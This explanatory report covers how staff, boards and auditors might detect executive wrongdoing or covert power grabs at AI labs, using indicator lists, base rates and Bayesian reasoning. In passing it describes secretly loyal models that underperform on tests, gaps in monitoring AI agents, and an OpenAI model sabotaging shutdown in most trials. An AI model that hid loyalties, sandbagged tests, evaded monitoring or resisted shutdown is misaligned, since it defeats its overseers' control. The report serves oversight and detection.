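# Spotting executive wrongdoing inside an AI lab: warning analysis, base rates and red flags

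## What is being watched for inside an AI lab, and by whom

Frontier AI companies, or AI labs, are the few firms that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They use their newest models internally, often for months, before releasing them to the public. During that time a handful of executives, the lab leadership, decide who may use a model, for what, and with how much computing power. Most of those decisions are ordinary management, but some could be misconduct. The worst case that researchers discuss is a covert power grab, in which lab leaders secretly try to gain power that no law, board or electorate has granted them. Nobody has established that this has ever happened. The people around those executives would have to recognise such an attempt, or some lesser wrongdoing, from the limited evidence that reaches them.

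In an invented but realistic case, a research engineer and about sixty colleagues have been using a strong new internal model for three weeks. On Monday her requests fail, and she sees a short notice that access is now limited to five executives for security reasons.

She can think of several explanations, any of which would produce the same notice she received. The model may be very good at breaking into computer systems, in which case cutting the number of users is sensible and she might have asked for it herself. Staff do have such worries. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, relaying an Axios report, describes employees who fear that in-house models could become too powerful to control, and several who doubt that management takes safety seriously. The company may also be short of computing power. Or the executives may be withholding a bad test result from the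 board, or may want the model for themselves.

### Three kinds of wrongdoing

Executive wrongdoing inside an AI lab could take quite different forms, and the form affects how often one should expect it and how easily anyone could see it.

The mildest kind of wrongdoing is misleading a board or the public, for instance by withholding a test result or overstating how carefully the company checked a model. It is probably also the most common, and it has a fair chance of being discovered because there is a statement to check and somebody else usually knows the truth. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024), the board members who voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 said they were worried about his candour. Some cases are less clear. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, accuses Anthropic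 of presenting itself as a supporter of regulation while quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt a dangerous training run. It is debatable whether this amounts to misleading anyone, since lobbying is legal and a company can favour regulation in general but dislike a particular form of it.

Breaking the law or the company's own safety commitments is more serious, and in one respect easier to judge, because the conduct can be checked against a written rule. For example, a team might skip a required test, or a model might go into internal use before its review has finished. The people who did the work will usually know, but outsiders may not.

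There is no established case of a covert power grab, and the people involved would take care to leave no visible signs. They would also need very few accomplices, for reasons given below.

This ordering by frequency is a judgement, since nobody appears to have counted any of the three at AI companies. If it is right, and the engineer's notice does point to misconduct, the misconduct is much more likely to be a hidden test result than a power grab. A power grab would almost certainly involve the milder kinds of misconduct first, because its organisers would have to deceive directors and get around access rules. Early evidence of the gravest wrongdoing would therefore look a lot like evidence of the lesser kinds, and the engineer could have something worth reporting without being able to say which kind she had found.

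### Why lab leaders are among the suspects

The case for taking the gravest kind of wrongdoing seriously rests largely on one long paper, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They argue that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whose ability to refuse has long been a check on power. AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy could make those people unnecessary. The paper identifies three risk factors.

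One danger being watched for is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. A lab can create one without anyone plotting to. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds a system to replace its senior engineers, and some staff want it to have ethical limits beyond what the law requires. Management successfully argues that such limits would hurt productivity. The finished system will carry out any lawful instruction, including one to tamper with the next generation of models.

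Another concern is secret loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Dave Banerjee, 2026) defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances a particular principal's interests while concealing this from everyone else with a legitimate stake, including the developer. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next model, that model builds it into its successor, and after some generations the descendants are running military equipment. The executive could be the only human who knows.

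The last factor is exclusive access, where a few people hold capabilities that nobody else has. They might also be able to hide how strong those capabilities are. Forethought noted that in 2025 no rule required companies to disclose publicly what their internal models could do, and that a secretly loyal model could underperform on tests when told to. The three factors also reinforce one another. An obedient workforce can insert secret loyalties, and sole access to the best research models makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find.

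Lab leaders rank beside heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators, mostly because of their position. They have great power over their own companies and a large say in how computing power is allocated. As models become more dangerous, Forethought expects companies to restrict ordinary staff's access to them, but warns that the restrictions may not bind chief executives, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. Automation also tends to concentrate access among leaders, because many researchers now have access for their work and will no longer need it once AI systems do that work. Banerjee adds that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements and will hold some of the last jobs to be automated.

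The engineer's notice fits the theory closely, but it fits the innocent explanation just as well, because companies have good reasons to restrict dangerous models.

These arguments describe what leaders would have the opportunity to do with much stronger AI, but offer little evidence of how many would do it. The scenarios are openly hypothetical, and Forethought says that all three factors depend on AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025. It judged that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very difficult at that time because it required so much technical work.

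That obstacle has shrunk somewhat. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) can already be trained to have simple secret loyalties that escape black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The same paper mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Nobody need have planned this, but a secret loyalty could produce that sort of behaviour. Technical work also requires fewer people as software takes over more of it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures that its model Claude writes over 90% of the code the company merges and "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six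 months earlier. People still set the overall direction.

Forethought suggests, in its discussion of remedies, that many of those who might seize power would be opportunists who act only if they find themselves able to. If that is right, there may be no hidden plan to discover when access to a model narrows. Five executives could restrict a model for honest reasons in March and find by October that nobody can stop them. Someone who looks only for bad intentions would see nothing for months. It makes more sense to also watch who has access and who can read the logs.

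### Who could notice

Rank-and-file staff see the raw events first. There are many of them and they talk to each other, which makes them hard to fool all at once. Speaking up is another matter. When nine current and former OpenAI employees went public with safety concerns in 2024, some serving colleagues would endorse their letter only anonymously, for fear of retaliation, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. (What whistleblower law does for such people comes later.)

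Staff also see less and less of the work itself. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans review under 0.01% of the internal activity of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. The paper is about the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, but the lack of review would help a dishonest executive just as much. An executive who gives an improper instruction to an agent instead of a human engineer leaves no human witness, and very probably no colleague will read the log entry.

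Security teams have the best view of the engineer's puzzle, because they can check whether the five executives' use still goes through the normal logging or whether someone asked for an exemption. But they work for the people they would be checking. The usual concept of insider risk makes this worse. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which an insider misuses authorised access to do harm. That works well enough for a contractor who copies files, but an executive may be the one who decides what counts as authorised. Forethought therefore wants security measures that hold against even the most senior insiders, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* lists monitoring of internal AI use among the safeguards. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated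 insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

Unlike the others, directors have the authority to demand an answer and dismiss anyone who refuses to give one. But they meet only occasionally, and much of what they know comes from management. A voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is meant to give boards other sources of information. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The structure resembles financial auditing, but the controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models, roughly what a model can do and whether it behaves as its makers intended. An executive who used a model for a bad purpose could pass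 all of these checks if the model itself behaved as intended.

Outside evaluators, the specialist groups that test models for dangerous abilities, might get closer. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to host independent evaluators who would examine oversight and operational practices as well as the models. Under the letter's conditions, the companies could not own the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. These conditions address a real weakness, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found evaluators working without uniform rules and in a lopsided relationship with the companies they assess. An evaluator who depends on a lab for access would find it hard to ask, for example, why five executives have kept a model for themselves.

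### Three methods and their vocabulary

Everyone on this list would face the same problem as the engineer: deciding how much suspicion an ambiguous sign warrants. Three bodies of work address this problem.

Warning intelligence is intelligence work that tries to foresee attacks and other hostile surprises. Its analysts list in advance what an adversary would have to do to prepare, then watch for those things. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar engineering in the 1950s, studies how observers detect a faint signal in noise. It separates how well they can tell the two apart from how readily they report a signal. Audit research on fraud examines which red flags, the auditors' term for conditions or behaviours associated with fraud, actually accompany it, and how well auditors use them.

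No published study seems to apply warning analysis, base rates or red flags to lab leaders, though there is work on related problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* builds warning indicators for AI systems that escape human control. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) borrows from personnel security, the vetting and monitoring of staff, and treats the AI system as the possible traitor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) does consider human-led coups, as one danger of using powerful models internally. The evidence for using these methods on lab leaders has to come from armies, psychology experiments and company accounts, and some of it will apply poorly to AI labs.

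The basic terms are easier to learn from a café example than from a lab one. Suppose a café owner suspects that one of her staff is stealing from the till. Before checking, she writes down what she would expect to see if he were stealing, which is a till more than £10 short at closing time on his shifts. That is an *indicator*, an observable event listed in advance. When the till is £14 short at the end of his Thursday shift, she has an *indication*, evidence that the listed event has happened.

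A café till can run short even when the staff are honest, because people miscount change, so miscounting is a *rival explanation* to theft. If the till runs short on one honest shift in twenty, the *baseline* is one in twenty. People often confuse this with the *base rate*, which is the share of workers in similar cafés who steal at all. The owner needs some idea of the base rate before she opens the till.

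Then she has to decide whether to raise the alarm. If she does and he has been stealing, that is a *hit*. If she does and he is honest, it is a *false alarm*, and she may lose a good employee. If she keeps quiet while he steals, it is a *miss*. Nobody hears about the fourth outcome, where he is honest and she keeps quiet, though it is by far the most common one in a normal café.

The engineer is worse off than the café owner on nearly every point. A reasonable indicator for her lab might be that only a few executives still have access to the strongest model *and* nobody outside that group can read the logs. She has seen access shrink but doesn't know who can read the logs. She also has no figure for the baseline, which is how often labs narrow access for honest reasons, and it will rise if Forethought is right about where access rules are heading. For the base rate of covert power grabs,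 she has a handful of companies, a few years of history and no established case. That suggests a low rate, but it isn't enough to tell how low. Nor did she have a list of indicators beforehand. She asked what the event might be a sign of only after seeing it, which makes it easy to fit almost anything to a suspicion.

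## How warning analysts build and use a list of indicators

American intelligence agencies began writing lists of warning signs to watch for in about 1948, according to Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). The lists set out what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. Grabo worked on warning for the US government for about thirty years and wrote the original version of the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. Her 1987 pamphlet, *Warning Intelligence*, traces warning as a speciality to the scares of the early Cold War, above all the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and describes the first efforts as small and informal.

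North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 caught U.S. intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Within weeks, a committee of several agencies, soon called the Watch Committee, was meeting every week to look for signs of the next attack. It reported directly to senior intelligence and policy officials and lasted until 1975, for most of that time with a full-time staff who worked only on warning.

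The early lists treated the communist countries as a single bloc. During the 1950s analysts wrote separate lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia, and later for the Soviet Union and China, because different adversaries prepare for war differently. The useful indicators also differ between AI labs. A chief executive who controls most of the votes at his company has no need to deceive or replace its directors, so analysts who relied on those signs would miss his wrongdoing.

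### From a suspicion to a list

Grabo's advice falls into a natural order, though she doesn't number the steps. The case of the engineer who lost access to her company's model on Monday is a fair test of that advice.

**State the suspected plan and its rivals.** The analyst writes down what the suspects may be doing and what they would count as success. Israeli analysts misjudged this before October 1973. They concluded, largely correctly, that Egypt could not win a war in Sinai, and so thought an attack unlikely. But President Sadat believed that even a military failure would bring him the political result he wanted. The engineer would make a similar mistake if she decided that five executives couldn't take over a country and looked no further. It would be more useful to write that the five intend to use the model for some months without the board knowing what for. She also lists the rival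 explanations she thought of on Monday on the same page.

**Analysts work backward from a plan to the steps it requires.** Grabo names three sources for identifying these steps: logic and long precedent, the adversary's own doctrine, and its conduct in a recent crisis. Logic gives the minimum, because any army that attacks has to supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. Doctrine adds detail, since staff officers mostly do what they were trained to do. Conduct in a real crisis is better still, and analysts refined their lists of Soviet indicators after watching the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

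An analyst can derive many indicators for the engineer's lab by logic. Executives who wanted to hide their use of a model would need access to it, computing power to run it, logs that nobody else reads, and a cover story for the sixty people they had locked out. The company's written policies are a rough substitute for doctrine, though they describe how honest managers would restrict a model. The analyst has no established past case to learn from.

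**Each requirement should describe something observable.** "The executives escape monitoring" is a conclusion, so the list should instead include an event such as "An administrator exempts an executive's account from logging." That event has a date and a record, and two people who disagree about the executive could still agree on whether it had happened. The military lists broke "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen or more specific acts for the same reason. Grabo would keep an item on the list even if nobody expected to detect it, because collectors sometimes get lucky.

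**Recording the baseline.** Grabo judges a sign by how rarely it has occurred in peacetime, including during crises that never led to war. Armies move troops constantly, but countries almost never carry out a full national mobilisation unless they expect to fight. At an AI lab, an auditor could count how often in the past two years the company had cut a model's users to fewer than ten, and record what happened to the logs each time. Suppose this had happened six times, and the security team could always read the logs. Another restriction would mean very little by itself, but the auditor would have reason to ask about it if the logs were sealed.

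**Analysts rank the indicators by how well they separate the rival hypotheses**, which a likelihood ratio can measure. A sign that a cautious company and a dishonest one would both produce, such as the engineer's notice, is nearly worthless, however alarming it feels. An exemption from logging is better evidence, because a company worried about security would normally want more logging. Grabo recommends marking every piece of information yes, no or maybe against each hypothesis, and she thought this painstaking work was behind most of the Watch Committee's successes.

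**Each indicator needs a status.** Analysts need to know whether the absence of a report means anything. Grabo distinguishes true negatives, where somebody looked and the thing had not happened, from a lack of information. She also observes that analysts who report that all is normal will be right about 95 per cent of the time even if they know nothing, because things usually are normal. A lab's list could use four levels: nobody has looked, somebody looked and found nothing, somebody has reported it, and records confirm it. Nobody has looked into who can read the engineer's logs, so that question is at the lowest level.

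The agencies also used to sort indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range ones, but later stopped. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, whereas the Soviet army prepared its 1956 intervention in Hungary within days. An analyst who labels a lab indicator "early" or "late" is therefore probably guessing.

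**Reviewing the evidence and the list.** Grabo thought nothing was as useful as a chronology, and noted that few analysts kept one because it takes so much work. Analysts enter each event under the date it happened, not the date it was reported, and include their own side's actions in case those explain the other events. The engineer might see from a chronology that access narrowed two days after a failed security test, or two days after a director asked to see the model's results. Analysts also need to revise the list. If labs come to restrict every strong model routinely, as Forethought expects, the restriction should move down the ranking or come off the list.

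### What someone can do, what they intend, and who decides

Grabo thinks an extraordinary build-up of force is often the best single evidence of an enemy's intent. She accepts, for commanders in the field, the old military rule that intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do and leave aside what he means to do. In November 1950 the US-led forces in Korea advanced because their leaders had decided that China didn't intend to enter the war, and the result was close to a disaster. But she denies that intentions are unknowable. In the spring of 1944, she argues, the German high command could not seriously have doubted that the Allies meant to use the vast army they had assembled across the Channel.

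That inference depends heavily on how much effort the capability takes to acquire. Governments don't call up half a million reservists lightly. But five executives can get sole access to a model with very little effort, and building powerful models is the company's ordinary business. Capability is therefore much weaker evidence of intention in a lab than on a border.

It is still worth watching because the opportunists Forethought describes would act only once they found they could. A board could restore the security team's access to the logs without deciding what the five executives intended.

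Grabo also distinguishes compiling indications from judging them. Ticking items off a list, she writes, "has never produced warning, and it never will". She compares the compiled facts to testimony in court, which is necessary for a verdict but doesn't determine it.

The compiler should keep doubtful fragments until there is a satisfactory explanation for them. The judge has to be stricter, and Grabo insists that a responsible analyst rarely if ever treats one report as grounds for an alert. But waiting for complete proof can delay a warning. American analysts took ten months to accept that the first two North Vietnamese regiments, which arrived in the winter of 1964–65, were in South Vietnam, partly because the evidence was of a new kind. Once they had accepted that whole regiments were coming south, they rarely needed more than two months to recognise a new one.

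This is a reason for a lab to let staff record an event without accusing anyone, and to leave the judgement to people who have seen the whole record. Those people will face another problem that Grabo knew well. A determined sceptic can find a harmless explanation for almost any sign, and can dismiss them all by considering them one at a time. But harmless explanations are often correct, so the best protection is to write them down beforehand and work out what else one would expect to see if they were true. For example, if a restriction was made for security reasons, there should be a written decision and somebody outside the favoured group who can describe the threat. If neither exists, the innocent explanation is somewhat less likely.

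### A framework for AI systems, and what changes for people

The closest existing model is the Institute for Security and Technology's framework of February 2026, which applies indications and warning to loss of control, meaning a state in which an AI system departs from its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results. The institute drew on closed-door discussions with AI companies and researchers, and on two crisis exercises. It names seven indicators:

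- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow its operators'
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal that it picked up in training
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after deployment

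Warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no indications have appeared, and level 1 means they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator, raise the level to 2. Level 3 covers consistent patterns across different deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm, or three or more indicators converging in one case. Level 5 is a fundamental failure of control with large-scale harm. The institute takes no position on which level applies today.

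Some of the seven indicators can be observed, as the method requires. Unauthorised acquisition, for instance, shows up as odd permission requests or unexpected network connections. Scheming depends more on judgement, since someone has to interpret the behaviour before saying that it is present. The upper levels are also more a measure of how much has already gone wrong than a warning, since the institute concedes that by level 4 the systems concerned may already be in use at scale.

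The framework's main limitation for this report is that it is about machines. Suppose an executive orders an AI agent to hide his work from the board, and it does. The agent's lies might count as deception, but the executive has not lost control of the agent, because it is doing exactly what he asked.

A list of indicators about people has to differ from one about AI models in several ways, including where its baselines come from. Researchers can run a model through the same situation many times. The institute cites tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Researchers can't repeat a chief executive's situation in this way, so baselines have to come from company records and from other executives.

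The entries on the list should describe acts rather than traits such as secrecy or ambition, which many honest executives share. They should also apply to whoever holds a given power, so that the list doesn't become a file on one disliked person. A false alarm can end an executive's career, which is more serious than the testing time lost to a false alarm about a model. An executive, unlike a model, may also have approved the list and may control the systems that record the acts it describes.

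A board can check innocent explanations more easily than the Watch Committee, which could not ask the Kremlin for the paperwork behind a troop movement. When the question is why a restriction exists, the board can ask its executives for the documents, and one email is often enough.

### Ten indicators for an AI lab

The table below illustrates what a list built this way might look like. Nobody has tested it, and there appear to be no published baselines for any of its rows.

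| Indicator | Step of a plan it would reflect | Innocent explanation | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access:** only a few executives can use the strongest model, and nobody outside the group can read the logs | Gaining sole, unobserved use of a capability | The model is dangerous, and the logs are closed during a leak inquiry | Security team; other staff see only that they have lost access |
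| **Compute use:** a large block of computing power runs for weeks with no project name or owner on record | Training or running a private model | A confidential product, or poor record-keeping | Infrastructure and finance teams |
| **Monitoring:** an executive's account gets an exemption from the automated monitoring of AI agents | Giving improper instructions without a witness | Legally privileged work or merger talks | Security engineers |
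| **Oversight changes:** the team that checks internal controls loses its direct line to the board | Removing people who could object | A reorganisation that moved many teams at once | The team itself; directors |
| **Unreviewed training:** someone alters a model after its final review and leaves no record of why | Building in a secret loyalty | An urgent repair, badly documented | Engineers who can read the training records |
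| **Test versions:** outside evaluators receive a different model from the one executives use | Hiding what the model can do | The newer version was not ready to share | Release engineers; evaluators, if they can compare versions |
| **Board papers:** a serious test result reaches executives but not directors | Deceiving the people with authority to intervene | The team is repeating a test it doesn't trust | Staff who ran the test; the board's secretary |
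| **Departures:** several security or oversight staff leave within months, and executives fill the posts with close associates | Replacing people who might refuse | Better pay elsewhere, and hiring through personal contacts | Colleagues, personnel staff, directors |
| **Outside systems:** a contract lets the lab update a model inside a government system without the customer's review | Extending control beyond the company | A standard maintenance clause | Lawyers; the customer's technical staff |
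| **Expired limits:** a temporary restriction continues past its end date with no written reason | Turning a convenient emergency into a permanent arrangement | The threat continues and nobody did the paperwork | Security team; directors who ask |

Departures are probably the weakest indicator, because people leave AI companies for many reasons and chief executives often hire friends. The monitoring exemption and the mismatched test versions look strongest, because a careful company would seldom need either and both should leave records. This ranking is a judgement, and a year of one lab's records could overturn it. For example, if the legal department requested a monitoring exemption every month, that indicator would fall close to the bottom. A single reorganisation could also set off several indicators at once, so counting them could overstate the evidence.

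The engineer could fill in the missing half of the model-access row without accusing anybody, by asking the security team whether the people who normally read this model's logs still have access. The suspicion would be much weaker if the team gave a plain yes. A no wouldn't prove it, but would give a director something specific to ask about.

### When collectors stop using their judgement

One of the largest indicator programmes of the Cold War shows how the method can go wrong even when officers collect diligently. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched Operation RYAN (a Russian abbreviation of "nuclear missile attack") because he believed the United States might be preparing a surprise strike. Soviet intelligence officers in Western capitals received lists of signs to watch for, including lights burning late in government buildings, unusual movements by officials and a rise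 in the price paid to blood donors.

Much of what is publicly known about RYAN in London comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for British intelligence and later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. One listed sign was a rise in the price paid to blood donors, but British donors were unpaid. A more serious problem was that officers had to report the listed signs whether or not they believed an attack was coming. According to Gordievsky, his colleagues in London were sceptical but sent alarming reports because Moscow demanded them. The reports then made Moscow more concerned, and it asked for more reports.

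RYAN's designers had a suspected plan and a set of observable signs, but they gave little weight to rival explanations and seem to have known little about how often those signs appeared in normal times. Officials work late for many reasons, and cleaners leave lights on. The officers in London could have supplied that context, but the reporting rules kept much of it from reaching Moscow. Historians disagree about how badly RYAN frightened the Soviet leadership, so it is better evidence of how reporting can go wrong than of how close the world came to war.

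A lab could repeat the error on a small scale. If a board told every team leader to report any listed signs each month, it would soon have dozens of reports of restricted models and resignations, many from people who thought the events were harmless. The board should also ask reporters what they think explains each event and how sure they are. Collectors can state their doubts and still leave the final judgement to others.

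### How well the method has been tested

Analysts have used indicator lists for more than seventy years, but there is little evidence about how well they work. Grabo claims a "demonstrably good record" for the indications method, and in her introduction she recalls a colleague's reminder that analysts who used it had forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed. But she later writes that the North Korean attack came without even an alert to the possibility.

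Her cases are also mostly crises that ended in war or came near it. She doesn't count how often similar signs led to nothing, although she mentions that after the invasion of Czechoslovakia analysts worried for a long time, on much thinner evidence, about a Soviet move against Romania. She also notes that after a crisis people nearly always judge more of the information relevant than they did at the time. She takes this as support for considering a wide range of information, but it could equally be hindsight.

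Indicator lists belong to a wider family of structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning more disciplined. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) examined these techniques in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They found that the agencies had promoted the techniques strongly but had made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. In a small pilot review, the minority of intelligence publications that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest, though some left their key assumptions or logic unclear. Considering more outcomes is useful but does not necessarily make analysts right more often, and Artner and colleagues did not claim that their results were conclusive.

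An editor's footnote in Grabo's book describes a slightly more encouraging result. In an experiment that Robert Folker published in 2000, familiarity with structured ways of comparing hypotheses seemed to give analysts an advantage. The experiment used only two historical scenarios, neither of which involved a company.

Grabo thought that writing a list of indicators might be more useful than anything else about it, because it forced analysts to examine in detail what an adversary would have to do. A lab's directors and security staff could get much of that benefit in an afternoon, before anyone was under suspicion. They would also find out which of the ten rows nobody at the company can currently check.

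## Why one anomaly proves little

Suppose the security team tells the engineer that only five executives have access to the model and nobody outside the group can read its logs. This is a fairly strong indication of wrongdoing. But even if honest companies hardly ever seal their logs, she can't conclude from that alone that these executives are probably hiding wrongdoing. She also has to consider how rare covert plans are, which can outweigh everything else she knows.

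### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes research that the CIA sponsored while he was an analyst there, to see whether the rule could help with strategic warning. The analysts used it in its odds form:

*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a chance of 1 in 500 is the same as odds of 1 to 499. The prior odds are the odds on a suspicion before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's illustration, an analyst thinks foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't. The likelihood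 ratio is then 2, so seeing the deployment doubles the odds on war, whatever they were before.

Suppose, using invented figures, that lab leaders are pursuing a covert plan in 1 lab-year in 500, where a lab-year is one company watched for one year. A restricted model with sealed logs appears in 60% of the years with a plan and 6% of innocent years, so this anomaly has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 6, or 10. Seeing it multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 499 by 10, giving odds of 10 to 499, or about a 2% probability that there is a plan.

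In 5,000 lab-years, there would be ten with a plan, and six of those would have sealed logs. About 6% of the 4,990 innocent years, or 299, would have them too. An auditor who investigated every case of sealed logs would open about 305 files and find a plan in six of them.

The anomaly is still evidence, since it makes a plan ten times more likely, but the starting probability was very low. Open logs would be mildly reassuring, lowering the probability from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 1,200.

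In this example, the executives are 98% likely to be innocent even though the logs are sealed. The 6% is the chance of seeing sealed logs if the executives are innocent. A common mistake is to read it as the chance that they are innocent if the logs are sealed, and so conclude that they are 94% likely to be guilty.

Courts have faced the same confusion when prosecutors accuse nurses of killing patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes the trial of Jane Bolding, an American intensive-care nurse. She had been the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An expert witness put the chance of coincidence at about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her in 1988 because the figures showed little more than that she was present.

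Even if the expert's number was right, it was the probability of the deaths if only chance was at work. The court also needed to consider how rarely nurses murder patients. Green and colleagues put proven cases at perhaps a dozen a year among many millions of health workers worldwide. Chance is not the only innocent explanation either, since a nurse might work more of the shifts when very sick patients arrive. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021) discusses the wrongful conviction of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse who received a life sentence before the courts declared her innocent in 2010.

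These trials resemble the engineer's problem in that investigators have to establish whether there was any crime at all, as well as who committed it. In most murder cases, everyone agrees that there has been a murder.

### The likelihood ratio depends on the rival explanation

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so it changes when the innocent one changes. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then, a sensible analyst already believes that the large country is at least trying to intimidate its neighbour, and a country that only wanted to intimidate would move troops too. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the troop movements barely change the odds of an invasion. If the country does invade, everyone will think the movements should have given it away.

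The same could happen with the sealed logs. The 6% is an average over quiet years and troubled ones. If the company discovered a leak last week and normally closes its logs during leak inquiries, sealed logs are almost as likely with honest executives as with dishonest ones, and the likelihood ratio might fall from 10 to 2 or less. If there is no leak and nobody can name another reason, the ratio might be well above 10. The engineer's original notice has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

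### What happens when a lab watches many signs

It is sensible for a board to watch for more signs, but doing so also produces more false alarms. Suppose the board tracks 20 indicators, each of which appears in 6% of innocent years, independently of the others. The chance that an innocent year shows none of them is 0.94^20, or about 29%. About 71% of innocent years would therefore show at least one indicator, and about 34% would show two or more. Even with ten indicators, the number in the table in the last section, 46% of innocent years would show at least one.

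A director who hears only that "one of our indicators has gone off" has therefore learned very little. If each of the 20 appears in 60% of guilty years, at least one of them is nearly certain to appear in a guilty year. But the same is true of 71% of innocent years, so the likelihood ratio of the bare report is only about 1.4. The director needs to know which indicator it was and what happened to the other nineteen. (Real indicators are seldom independent, which is one of the difficulties in combining several of them.)

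The engineer, who had no list, is in a worse position because she doesn't know how many other odd things would have caught her attention. Green and colleagues make a similar point using a California couple who won two separate lotteries on the same day, which by one estimate had a probability of about one in 26 trillion. Few people took this as proof that the lotteries were rigged, since so many people buy tickets. A large lab has hundreds or thousands of employees who each see many decisions, so somebody there will regularly see a very strange coincidence. A list written in advance helps because it at least fixes how many different oddities could count as warning signs.

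### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the polygraph tests the US government used to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories and other sensitive sites. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the person is lying.

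The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. An agency can set such a test to fail people on weak signs of lying or only on strong ones. The last two columns of the table come from dividing the council's figures.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail | Likelihood ratio of failing |
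|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% | 51 |

At the sensitive setting, the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the strict setting, nearly all the loyal staff pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. Failing the strict test is powerful evidence, with a likelihood ratio about five times that of the sealed logs, yet 39 of the 41 people who fail it are innocent.

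The council ran the same test on 10,000 imaginary criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of those who failed at the sensitive setting, 83% were guilty, as were 98% of those who failed at the strict one. These results differed from the earlier ones only because the share of guilty people taking the test had changed, not because the test was any better.

The share of people who are guilty usually matters more than the quality of the test. The National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same review, gives the number of innocent people who fail for every guilty person who fails, when the test is set to catch 80% of the guilty. If 1 person in 1,000 is guilty, improving the test from barely better than guessing (0.60) to very good (0.90) cuts that number from 741 to 208. If 1 person in 100 is guilty, the very good test brings it down to 21.

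The council deliberately assumed a better test than it thought existed. It relied on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and judged their quality low and their accuracy figures too high. Nobody knows how accurate any indicator is in an AI lab, so the exact figures shouldn't be carried over there, but the arithmetic applies to any imperfect test for something rare.

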